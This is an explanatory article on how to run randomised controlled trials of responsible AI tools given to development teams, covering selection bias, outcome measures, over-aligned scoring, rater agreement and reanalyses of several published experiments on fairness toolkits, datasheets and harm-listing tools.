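# Randomised controlled trials of interventions on AI development teams: choosing outcome measures and defining a control group

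## What is being tested, and what a controlled trial estimates

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly give their developers "responsible AI tools", which are meant to catch ethical problems. These include software that compares a model's mistakes across groups of people, checklists, templates for describing a dataset, and training sessions. A tool such as a fairness checklist changes a model only if someone on the team does something different because of it, and researchers can test whether anyone does.

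A randomised controlled trial is one way to test whether a tool helps AI development teams. Researchers randomly assign developers or whole teams either to receive the tool or to join a control group, then compare the two groups' results. The control group's results estimate what would have happened without the tool. Researchers in medicine and education have long used this design, but trials on AI teams are still rare. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure and what the control group should get.

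### Five kinds of tool

Trials could test many different tools. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports 938 entries in the OECD's tool catalogue as of July 2025. The catalogue sorts them into technical, procedural and educational tools, with educational tools the fewest.

Fairness toolkits are technical tools, and Fairlearn, a free software library that began at Microsoft in 2018, is typical. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Fairlearn*. A developer gives it the correct answers for a set of cases, the model's predictions and each person's group. The library returns the error rate, or another measure of performance, for each group. If a lending model wrongly turns down 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 18% in another, the difference of eight percentage points is a fairness metric, a number that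 compares a model's results across groups. The library also contains algorithms for reducing such gaps by altering the training data, constraining the training, or setting a separate decision threshold for each group afterwards. Its maintainers warn that no software can guarantee fairness, and that the right conclusion is sometimes not to deploy the system.

Checklists are procedural interventions. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, for example, is a set of questions for a team to consider. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as one of very few tools that cover every stage from the first idea for a system to its monitoring after release. Teams adapt such lists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers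 customised checklist items and built them into their own workflows. This is probably good practice, but it makes a trial harder to run, because two teams given the same checklist may end up using different versions.

Documentation tools are templates, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names datasheets and model cards as the two standard ones. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset record how they collected it, what ethical questions it raises and what uses they intend for it. A model card summarises a trained model's purpose, performance and risks.

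In an impact assessment, a team describes a system and its purpose before deployment and estimates the harm it could do. One scheme in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns a system one of four levels based on how reversible its effects are, how long they last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have. Duties increase with the level, and at the fourth they include peer review, publication and a human in the decision loop.

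Finally, ethics training aims at developers' own judgement. Google's engineering teams took part in more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops between 2019 and 2025, in which facilitators used invented scenarios to get engineers to discuss the moral side of their technology. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) drew on that experience to list 24 ways such workshops fail to engage engineers. They acknowledge that participation was voluntary and that they had no formal outcome measures. The workshops therefore produced hypotheses about why engineers disengage, but no estimate of the training's effects.

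### The effect on one team, and on four

Such an estimate needs a definition of the effect, and the standard one uses potential outcomes. Take a team *i* and a measure *Y* of its work, for instance how many of its ten most recent models it checked, before release, for differences in error rates between groups. Yᵢ(1) is that number if the team has the tool. Yᵢ(0) is the number for the same team, over the same months, if it does not. The causal effect of the tool on the team is the difference:

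τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

A team either has the tool in those months or goes without, so researchers can observe only one of the two numbers. They therefore estimate the average effect over many teams rather than the effect on a single team. The table below uses invented figures to show both numbers for four teams.

| Team | Models checked without the tool, Yᵢ(0) | Models checked with the tool, Yᵢ(1) | Effect, τᵢ | Takes up the tool if free to choose |
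|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | No |

The average effect is 1.5 models. Now let the company offer the tool to everyone and leave the choice to the teams. A and B already care about the subject and take it up; C and D ignore it. An analyst sees 7 and 6 among the adopters and 2 and 1 among the others, and reports a difference of 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 models, more than three times the truth. The observed difference has two parts:

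adopters' mean − non-adopters' mean = mean effect on adopters + (adopters' mean Y(0) − non-adopters' mean Y(0))

5 = 1 + (5.5 − 1.5)

The bracketed term is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even without the tool. More data would not remove it, because a survey of 400 teams with the same habits would give the same 5.

Evaluations of responsible AI tools are open to this error. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which reports its own experiment, points out that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer for such evaluations, and that earlier studies did not control for motivation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets standards for trials of how access to AI affects people's performance, similarly warns that keener adopters, or other changes in the organisation at the same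 time, can make it look as if there is a benefit when there is none.

If teams are chosen by lot, their habits don't affect their chance of getting the tool. If two of the four teams get it, there are six possible pairs, each equally likely to be drawn.

| Teams with the tool | Their mean | Control group's mean | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| A and C | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
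| A and D | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B and D | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |

The six estimates average 1.5, exactly the true effect, which is all statisticians mean when they call a method unbiased. According to the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), random assignment ensures that researchers can attribute differences in outcomes to the intervention and not to pre-existing differences, but four teams are too few for that. One of the six possible assignments repeats the adopters' comparison, with its misleading estimate of 5.0, and another makes a helpful tool look harmful. Using more teams makes such large errors less likely. The standard deviation of the estimates is 2.1 models with four teams and about 0.37 with a hundred teams in the same proportions, fifty on each side.

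The notation also rests on assumptions that AI teams can easily break. Writing Yᵢ(1) as one number assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) notes that many responsible AI tools are software whose functions may change over time. It also assumes that a team's result does not depend on which other teams have the tool. A control team that shares an office or a code base with a treated team may pick up the tool from it (spillover), and the control group then no longer shows what happens without the tool. Finally, Yᵢ(0) is undefined until someone chooses the comparator, which is what the control group receives. "Without the tool" could mean with nothing, with the team's usual practice or with a rival tool.

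### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but someone still has to choose what to test. Berman and colleagues separate three questions. Usability is how easily a particular group of people can use a tool. Efficacy is whether the tool can produce the intended result in ideal experimental conditions. Effectiveness is how far its use causes the intended change in real working conditions.

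Their example is a laboratory session in which participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with a software toolkit. If the computer and the data resemble those at work, success in the session is fair evidence that people will be able to use the toolkit. It is poor evidence of effectiveness, because AI development is mostly team work and a participant alone in a laboratory has no manager to persuade and no colleagues who must act on the findings. Randomising the participants would make the session a sound test of efficacy, but still not of effectiveness.

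People can also find a tool easy to operate and still misuse its results. Deng and colleagues describe data scientists who placed too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and so explained away suspicious behaviour in a model. Other practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify the model. Some tools are also meant to interrupt habits. A workshop guide that works by making a team stop and think about the people its product could hurt may score badly on convenience for that reason.

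A study has internal validity if the tool, and nothing else, explains the difference between the groups. Random assignment is the main protection, though participants who drop out or switch groups can undo it. External validity is how far the finding holds for other people, companies and tasks. A single trial provides little evidence of this by itself, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task and organisational setting to which they think a result applies.

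If researchers recruit only enthusiastic volunteers and then randomise them, the trial gives a sound estimate for enthusiasts, but that estimate may be too high or too low for everyone else. Berman and colleagues worry that highly engaged participants will lead evaluators to overestimate a tool's effect, which seems the more likely error. In the four-team example, however, a trial on teams like A and B would underestimate the effect on other teams, because A and B had less room to improve.

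Berman and colleagues also describe a trade-off. A tightly controlled laboratory task has strong internal validity, but its results may not generalise. A long study of daily use at several companies is more likely to generalise, but its internal validity is weaker because so many other things vary between the teams. This is true of the studies they have in mind, but the weakness of the workplace studies comes more from the lack of random assignment than from the workplace setting. A company that randomises its own teams, on real projects, can keep much of both strengths, though it then has to cope with reorganisations, deadlines and teams that talk to each other.

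### The theory of change

A tool given to an AI development team can fail at several points before it benefits anyone outside the company. A theory of change sets out these points as a chain of causal statements. Berman and colleagues give the example of a template for documenting datasets. *If* the makers of a dataset use the template to record its relevant characteristics, and *if* practitioners review that record before deciding whether to use the dataset, *then* people will train models only on data suited to the task.

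Researchers can check each "if", and each has its own confounders, the outside factors that could produce or mask an effect. For example, the makers' expertise and experience affect which characteristics they think are worth recording. Practitioners who read that a dataset is unsuitable may also use it anyway because they have no alternative.

The template's overall effect is the product of the success rates at each step in the chain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the template yields an accurate record for 60% of datasets, that practitioners read half of those records, and that 40% of the readers who discover a mismatch switch to other data. The template then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of unsuitable uses. Researchers who counted only completed templates would report a large effect. Researchers who counted only unsuitable uses would need many teams to detect any change, and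 if they found none, they would not know why. Measuring every step takes more work, but it shows where the effect is lost.

Filling in the template and reading the result are practice outcomes, which measure what developers do, while the error rates of the finished model are a system outcome, which measures what they build. The theory of change is the argument that connects the two. Berman and colleagues ask evaluators who cannot test a link in that argument to at least write down the assumption behind it, so that a company considering the tool can judge whether the assumption holds there.

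### How researchers have evaluated the tools so far

Berman and colleagues wanted to know what evaluators of these tools had measured. In late 2022 they searched earlier reviews and a large digital library of computing research, and listed 243 tools. They excluded 98, including 35 mathematical methods that practitioners could not use directly and 17 that were general principles. From the remaining 145 they chose a varied sample of 27, along with 37 publications about them. Fifteen of the 27 tools came from industry. The 27 included ten software toolkits, six transparency aids such as documentation, and five workshop guides.

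Workshops were the most common method of evaluation, used in nine publications. Seven publications offered a worked example, and seven added a survey to some other activity. Four presented an illustrative case study. Three used think-aloud interviews, in which participants say what they are thinking as they use the tool. Three ran a survey on its own, and three reported the developers' own experience. Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people while they work), focus groups and other interviews were each used in two. The list does not include controlled experiments, although one publication compared an automated tool with an interactive one.

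Four of the 37 publications directly addressed effectiveness. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and one over a series of pilot workshops. A third credited its guide with an impact on society. The fourth only remarked that user-focused measures capture part of what makes a project succeed. Many of the other evaluations had one person use the tool on a public dataset, such as income records from the 1994 US census, and described the task as realistic. In one, participants were told that they were the decision-maker for their team and then read a colleague's analysis alone. Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth and read only public, English-language documents, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. Companies may also have run better tests and kept them private.

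Kuehnert and colleagues searched more widely. From 1,313 papers, they identified 226 governance tools and looked for any sign that the creators of each had checked its usability or effectiveness. They found one for 82 tools, or 36.3%. (Their paper gives the remainder as 151 tools and 63.7%; the percentage is right, but the number should be 144.) A hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough to count, and model cards qualified with two hypothetical case studies. Since the figure combines usability with effectiveness, the share of tools whose creators had evidence of effectiveness is presumably much smaller. The count excludes any later tests by independent researchers, but Kuehnert and colleagues doubt that busy organisations would look for them. They fear that untested tools create "a false sense of assurance", because a company that has worked through one may believe that it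 has dealt with the problem.

A later review suggests that experiments have remained rare. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in industry, published up to August 2025, and found two that used controlled experiments. Interviews featured in 106, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. The review excludes studies that involved only students, academics or crowdworkers, so it misses some experiments, but two in 161 is very few for a field that makes so many recommendations. Practitioners have started using fairness toolkits even though there are few experiments. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners had little familiarity with the toolkits, but since 2023 researchers have found them using and adapting the toolkits in daily work.

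Deng and colleagues call for tests of tools in the field, and they favour long-term observation and ethnography, in which researchers spend extended periods with a team. Such work can show a checklist turning into a box-ticking exercise month by month, but it can't show what the same team would have done without the checklist, Yᵢ(0). Berman and colleagues would add experiments, or close substitutes where random assignment is impossible. They report that evaluators lack money and access to working teams. They also say the field had no clearly defined set of measures for changes in development work or in the resulting systems, and no account of "how to think about what might constitute a control group".

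## Measuring changes in how a team works

To compare practice outcomes between groups, researchers need a way to quantify what developers do. They can ask developers about their own work, present them with a hypothetical case, have them think aloud during a task, watch them and fill in a checklist, read their code and activity logs, or grade a document they write. With any of these methods, a group that has the tool can score higher without working better, though the reasons differ by method.

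### What developers say and what their code shows

Self-report is the cheapest way to measure changes in how a team works, but a questionnaire records only what developers believe, or are willing to say, about their own work. Researchers can't blind the scoring, because developers rate themselves and know whether they got the tool. Someone who has just spent an hour with a fairness toolkit can guess what the researchers hope to hear. Developers can also misremember their work, and can misjudge even how fast they worked.

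Participants can exaggerate more easily in a questionnaire than in their code. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) collected opinions and code from 51 data scientists, whom they asked to build a model that would approve or refuse loans with no human oversight. Retrograde is their add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in blocks. It displays a note when, for instance, a dataset contains race or gender, or when entries are missing more often for one group than for another. The researchers randomly assigned 17 people to see the notes throughout the two-hour task, 17 to see them only near the end and 17 to see none. The researchers built the dataset so that 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants had approved loans, and they asked about fairness only in the final questionnaire. Afterwards, two of the researchers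 read every notebook and recorded which columns the final model used and how the participant had treated missing data. The server also logged each block of code and when it ran.

| Number of participants, out of 17 in each group | No notes | Notes near the end | Notes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the use of race or gender problematic | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 | 11 | 5 |
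| Used ZIP code, which was correlated with race | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Deleted every row with a missing entry | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Filled in missing entries with estimates | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Merged inconsistent category labels | 8 | 7 | 5 |

On the questionnaire, the two groups differed only modestly, with 10 participants who saw continuous notes calling the use of race or gender problematic, against 7 who saw no notes. The gap was much larger in the code, where 5 participants with continuous notes used race or gender, against 12 without notes. The group without notes had 17 members, so at least two of them must have called the practice problematic and done it anyway. One participant who saw the notes throughout also kept the columns because they improved accuracy.

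Harrison and colleagues ran no statistical tests between the groups because they thought the groups were too small. A Fisher exact test comparing 5 with 12 gives a p-value of about 0.04. That is encouraging, but it is only one of several comparisons they could have made.

Logs and code record what a developer did but not why, so a developer who deletes the race column and keeps the ZIP code looks careful on one measure and not on another. The researchers had put inconsistent labels only in the race column, and participants who had already dropped that column had no reason to clean it. This is why the notes appear, in the last row of the table, to have made people worse at cleaning data. Logs can also make a tool look more effective than it is. If a toolkit writes an entry every time someone opens it, the treated group will have more entries whether or not anyone reads the results.

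The scorers can be blinded, at least in principle, if someone outside the trial removes the notes and other traces of the tool from each notebook before two people score it independently. Harrison and colleagues describe two readers but do not mention blinding.

### Hypothetical cases and thinking aloud

In a hypothetical case, researchers describe a situation in a paragraph or two and developers say what they would do. Researchers have used such cases to test, for example, whether reading a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. Everyone answers the same questions, and graders can mark anonymous answers without knowing who had the intervention. But the researchers have already picked out the ethical problem, and developers sacrifice nothing by giving the right answer. Training may therefore teach people what a good answer looks like without changing how they work.

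Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers would spot problems that nobody had pointed out, and whether a datasheet would help. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them all a set of photographs and the same brief, in which a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet about the photographs.

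The materials contained several deliberate problems. Of the 171 photographs, 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, so a model trained on them might well perform worse on everyone else. The people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. Participants worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers and thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens. In the interview that followed, the questions moved gradually from the participant's plan to its limits, and only the last was explicitly about ethical or legal issues.

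Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical issue before the interview began, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). With so few people, chance could easily produce such a gap (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.22). According to the dissertation's abstract, engineers with datasheets also noticed issues earlier, but in the chapter itself Boyd was not confident enough in the timings to report them as a measure.

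By the end of the interview, all 12 people in the control group had named an issue, as had 10 of the 11 people with a datasheet. The other person had not read it. The two groups may therefore have noticed problems equally often, and the datasheet may only have shown people that such problems were worth mentioning. Boyd accepts this possibility but argues that a datasheet that had the same effect at work would still be useful.

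Thinking aloud captures reasoning that doesn't show up in the code participants write, but a researcher has to decide which remarks count. Boyd counted a remark that facial recognition is "scary" as noticing an ethical issue, but did not count a mention of a troubling use if the speaker voiced no objection. Other researchers could reasonably classify these remarks differently. The usual safeguard is to remove references to the intervention from the transcripts and have two people code them separately, but Boyd describes coding the sessions alone.

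The experiment also shows that noticing a problem is very different from acting on it. Boyd distinguishes recognising an issue, working out its particulars, and judgement, which means deciding what to do and doing it. Participants offered too little unprompted judgement for the groups to be compared. Many worried about privacy, but only two proposed anything to protect it. The four who suggested replacing the whole dataset had all received the datasheet, which is a hint that it helps with decisions too. But they only had to suggest the replacement, not find new photographs or explain the delay to a client.

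### Twelve practices and twelve data scientists

An observer with a checklist can record what people do as well as what they say. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare a story with a software toolkit. They believe this was the first controlled experiment on changing behaviour in responsible data science, although Boyd had already run a randomised experiment, as had Harrison and colleagues.

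The 12 participants each had at least five years' experience. The recruitment messages did not mention responsible data science, to avoid tipping them off. Each person built two models in separate sessions of about an hour, at least a day apart, sharing their screen over a recorded video call. One task was to predict the risk of bank loans from German credit data, and the other was to predict incomes from US census data so that a state could allocate housing aid. The researchers varied which dataset came first.

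Nobody received an intervention in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned six people to read a short story and six to use Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that audits models for bias. The loan-task version of the story described a history of prejudice in lending and reported that 56% of the female applicants evaluated would have received an unfair offer.

The researchers scored each session against a list of 12 responsible practices. The table gives the number of people in each group of six who carried out each practice.

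| Practice | Story group, session 1 | Story group, with story | Toolkit group, session 1 | Toolkit group, with toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the data's distributions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Deal with missing values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Convert data into usable formats | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explore subgroups | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduce bias in the data before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Use a fairness-aware algorithm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
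| Compare several types of model | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Tune the model's settings | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Inspect the model's performance | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Audit predictions for bias | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Go back and revise earlier steps | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct the model's outputs for fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average number of practices per person** | **2.8** | **5.7** | **3.7** | **8.2** |

The last column contains a small error. Its 12 counts add up to 50, while the participants' individual totals add up to 49, which is where the average of 8.2 comes from. (The paper's text has 8.1.)

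The average rose by 2.8 practices with the story and by 4.5 with the toolkit, and Dong and colleagues found both increases statistically significant. But every participant did the control session first, so the increases mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of doing such a task a second time, as the researchers acknowledge. This is a serious worry because most of the extra ticks (11 of 17 in the story group and 16 of 28 in the toolkit group) were for ordinary modelling practices that are not specifically about fairness, such as comparing models, tuning them and revising earlier steps. People may well do more of these once they know the format.

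Participants were randomly assigned to the story or the toolkit, and both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice should not bias the comparison between them. The toolkit group gained 1.7 more practices on the checklist than the story group. With six people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.2 to 3.5, so the toolkit is probably better on this checklist, but the experiment is not conclusive. Small groups can also differ by chance. All three women in the study were in the story group, where several participants said they could identify with the women in the story.

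The printed effect sizes need correcting. For paired measurements like these, Cohen's *d* can be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people:

story: 9.21 / √6 = 3.76

toolkit: 6.26 / √6 = 2.56

Dong and colleagues swap the two values of *d*, printing 2.56 for the story and 3.76 for the toolkit, and swap the confidence intervals too. A recalculation from the participants' totals confirms the error. This version of *d* is larger when everyone changes by a similar amount. People in the story group all gained between two and four practices, while gains in the toolkit group ranged from two to six, so the story's larger corrected *d* does not mean that it worked better.

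Dong and colleagues also measured the fairness of the finished models, using the false discovery rate, which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. They divided the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the other group, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit, a large and statistically significant improvement, and from 2.05 to 1.65 with the story, a change that could be due to chance.

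Average accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.58 with the toolkit and rose from 0.59 to 0.60 with the story. The researchers describe this in the abstract as maintaining baseline accuracy, but concede in the text that the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. The figures are also oddly low. In the standard versions of both datasets, a model that always predicts the more common outcome is right at least 70% of the time, so either the models were weak or the researchers calculated accuracy in some other way.

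The toolkit made the work harder. On a seven-point scale, average ratings of mental demand rose from 1.7 to 3.0 and ratings of effort from 1.0 to 2.8, while the story made no significant difference to workload. Practice may have hidden part of the workload the toolkit added. Participants also rated how the intervention had influenced their motivation, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 2 in both groups, so all 12 people must have given the highest possible answer, and the question could not show whether the story and the toolkit affected motivation differently.

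### When the checklist describes the tool

Dong and colleagues do not report using a second or blinded rater for the checklist. Blinding would have been difficult because anyone watching the recording can see Aequitas on the screen. An assistant could remove Aequitas from the notebooks before scoring, but that would also remove the evidence for one of the 12 practices, auditing predictions for bias, which is what the toolkit does.

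Berman and colleagues look to education for ways of evaluating responsible AI tools, particularly to the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education's research institute set up to judge the quality of studies of teaching. Its standards (2022) require an outcome to measure what it is supposed to measure, do so reliably, be collected in the same way in both groups and not be over-aligned with the intervention. An over-aligned measure is typically something like a reading test built from passages that only the treated pupils have studied. Their higher scores may show that they remember the passages, not that they read better. The Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol, Version 5.1* (2025) still applies these standards to new reviews.

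An outcome measure has to align with the intervention to some extent, so a trial of a fairness toolkit must measure something related to fairness. One way to check whether an item is too closely aligned is to ask whether someone in the control group could earn the point without the intervention's materials, and whether someone in the treated group could follow the instructions and still fail to earn it. Bias auditing passes the first check, since four people in the story group audited their models without Aequitas. It fails the second because the researchers told the toolkit group to complete the task with an auditing tool, so anyone who followed the instructions earned the point.

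Without that item, the toolkit's gain falls from 4.5 practices to 3.5 and the story's from 2.83 to 2.17, so the toolkit's lead narrows from 1.67 to 1.33. Dropping the item slightly understates the story's effect, because nobody gave that group an audit and its four ticks reflect a real change in behaviour. Over-alignment therefore explains part of the toolkit's result but not most of it. Other items could be partly over-aligned too, such as revising earlier steps, if the toolkit's charts prompt people to do so. But participants still have to decide to revise, and a good toolkit ought to encourage that decision.

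Boyd's experiment has a similar weakness. The datasheet stated that the photographs were mostly of white people and men, and that the people in them might not have consented. Of the seven participants who raised an issue unprompted, four first did so while reading the datasheet. This is a benefit, since one purpose of a datasheet is to point out problems, but it does not show that engineers became better at finding problems themselves. To test that more fairly, researchers could plant an issue that the datasheet does not mention, or afterwards give everyone a new dataset without a datasheet.

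The risk is greatest when the people who made a tool also choose the measure. In the education studies recorded by the Clearinghouse, average effects are larger on measures developed by people with a possible stake in the intervention than on independent measures.

### Graded documents

Many responsible AI tools are meant to improve written documents, such as risk assessments or lists of possible harms, which researchers can collect and grade. *Farsight* (2024) does this for a tool of the same name, which uses a language model to suggest how an AI application might be misused and whom it might hurt. The study recruited 42 people at Google who build prototypes by writing prompts for language models. It randomly assigned them, subject to availability, to three groups of 14, which used Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined two existing resources.

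Everyone first spent ten minutes alone listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then listed harms for a toxicity classifier using their assigned tool. Finally, they worked alone again, on an article summariser. The number of harms people found alone rose by an average of 2.42 after Farsight and 3.00 after Farsight Lite, and fell by 0.14 after the written guide. *Farsight* reports tests of the change within each group, not of the difference between groups, although the gap of about three harms is large.

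This comparison largely avoids over-alignment because nobody had a tool during the first or last task. A second comparison in the same study does not avoid it. Twenty-eight participants used both the guide and one version of Farsight, and they listed about four more harms with Farsight. But the software had written many of those harms, and participants only had to select the ones they agreed with. The result shows that a language model can add harms to a list, but it doesn't show a change in how people think.

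Because a longer list of harms may not be a better one, seven raters also judged how likely and how severe the harms were. The researchers removed duplicates, shuffled all 989 harms and hid which tool each had come from, and three raters scored each harm. This blinding was the most careful in the four experiments, but it was imperfect because four of the raters had co-written the paper, and raters may be able to recognise a sentence that a language model wrote.

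The ratings showed no significant difference in likelihood or severity between the tools. Before accepting that the tools made no difference, one has to know whether the raters agreed with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement that researchers observe, *p*ₒ, with the agreement they would expect by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 risk assessments is adequate. Each approves 80, and they give the same verdict on 74. If each had approved 80% at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so their 74% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

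In *Farsight*, average agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage journalists' reputations as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. The paper suggests that people with different experience see harms differently, and that more or better raters would not remove the disagreement.

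If raters are blinded, this kind of noise does not favour either group, but it can hide a real effect. When researchers express an effect in standard deviations, noise shrinks it:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the documents. At a reliability of 0.25, a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations appears as 0.4, and a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect it. The lack of a difference in severity is therefore weak evidence about whether Farsight's extra harms were as serious as the others. Narrower questions would probably improve reliability, because raters are more likely to agree on whether a document names an affected group than on how badly that group would suffer.

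### Working under observation

People often behave better when they know that someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In a controlled trial this does less damage than one might expect, because the researchers usually watch both groups. Suppose that observation adds *h*₁ practices to the treated group's score and *h*₀ to the control group's. The trial then estimates

true effect + (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

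and if the two are equal they cancel out. They may not be equal, because an intervention can also tell participants what the observer is looking for. The data scientists who read about sexist lending in the study by Dong and colleagues then built a model while a researcher recorded their screen. Most people in that position would probably check for bias, including some who would never do so at work. In the first session they had been just as visible but had no reason to think that the study was about fairness. If observation was worth half a practice then and two practices after the story, 1.5 of the story's 2.8 extra practices would have nothing to do with a lasting change in habits.

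Researchers can limit such hints. Boyd did not ask participants about their own race or gender, because the question might have revealed an interest in representation. Outside events are harder to control. Boyd's sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias. That would not favour either group, but it could reduce the datasheet's effect.

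Measuring practice long after the intervention would be a stronger test. All four experiments measured it while people used the tool or immediately afterwards, so none can show whether the change lasted until the following week. A company could instead count bias audits in its ordinary code history over the months after a training session, provided it told both groups the same thing about monitoring. Developers might still behave a little better because they knew someone would read their code, but they would have to keep doing so through real deadlines.

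## Measuring changes in the systems a team builds

Developers can follow every item on a checklist and still release a model that makes more mistakes about one group than another. Researchers can measure system outcomes by running the model on cases with known answers, without observing the developers or relying on them to report honestly. However, researchers can express a gap between groups in many ways, and these can give conflicting results. Chance alone can also produce a gap that looks worth fixing.

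### Four hundred engineers and one task

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same task of predicting people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. Each engineer trained a model on a sample of people from an OECD survey of adult skills, then predicted the scores of 20,000 other respondents. The researchers already had everyone's real score, whereas a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

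About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The bootcamp participants averaged 1.2 years' work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years' experience.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four arms.

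| Arm | Training data | Extra material |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample |

The biased sample over-represented people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. A model trained on it would tend to underestimate women's scores.

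Within each arm, the researchers also randomised the incentives. Students had to reach one of two levels of accuracy to pass, and those who passed earned extra credit at one of two rates. The graders measured accuracy on a representative population, so a student who corrected for the skewed sample could expect a better mark. Companies often don't reward fairness work in this way, so a tool that worked in this trial might have less effect in a company.

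Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and a third of that benefit came from effort, as they worked longer and responded more to the incentives, probably because an hour's work achieves more with good data. Women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias did not write detectably fairer code. But two male programmers' errors were more likely to be correlated with each other, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled out more error than averaging two men's. The published four-page summary gives the direction of these results but refers readers to a 44-page working paper for effect sizes.

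The researchers randomised engineers, so the experiment has roughly a hundred independent results in each arm, even though the engineers made 8.2 million predictions in total. Testing each model on more people would measure the models' behaviour more precisely, but it wouldn't show how other engineers would have responded to the reminder.

### What the reminder changed

Engineers who received only the reminder built more accurate models than the control group, but Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to lower variance and not to lower bias. In statistics these words have exact meanings. If a model's error is its prediction minus the person's true score, then bias is the average error and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Together they make up the mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy on which lower is better:

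mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The table shows invented figures for three models' predictions of women's scores.

| Model | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | 40 | 1,700 |
| Less variance | −10 | 36 | 1,396 |
| Less bias | 0 | 40 | 1,600 |

The second model cuts the mean squared error by 18% but still underestimates women by ten points on average. The third removes that underestimate completely but cuts the error by only 6%. Which of the two someone prefers depends on whether they care more about overall accuracy or fair predictions for women.

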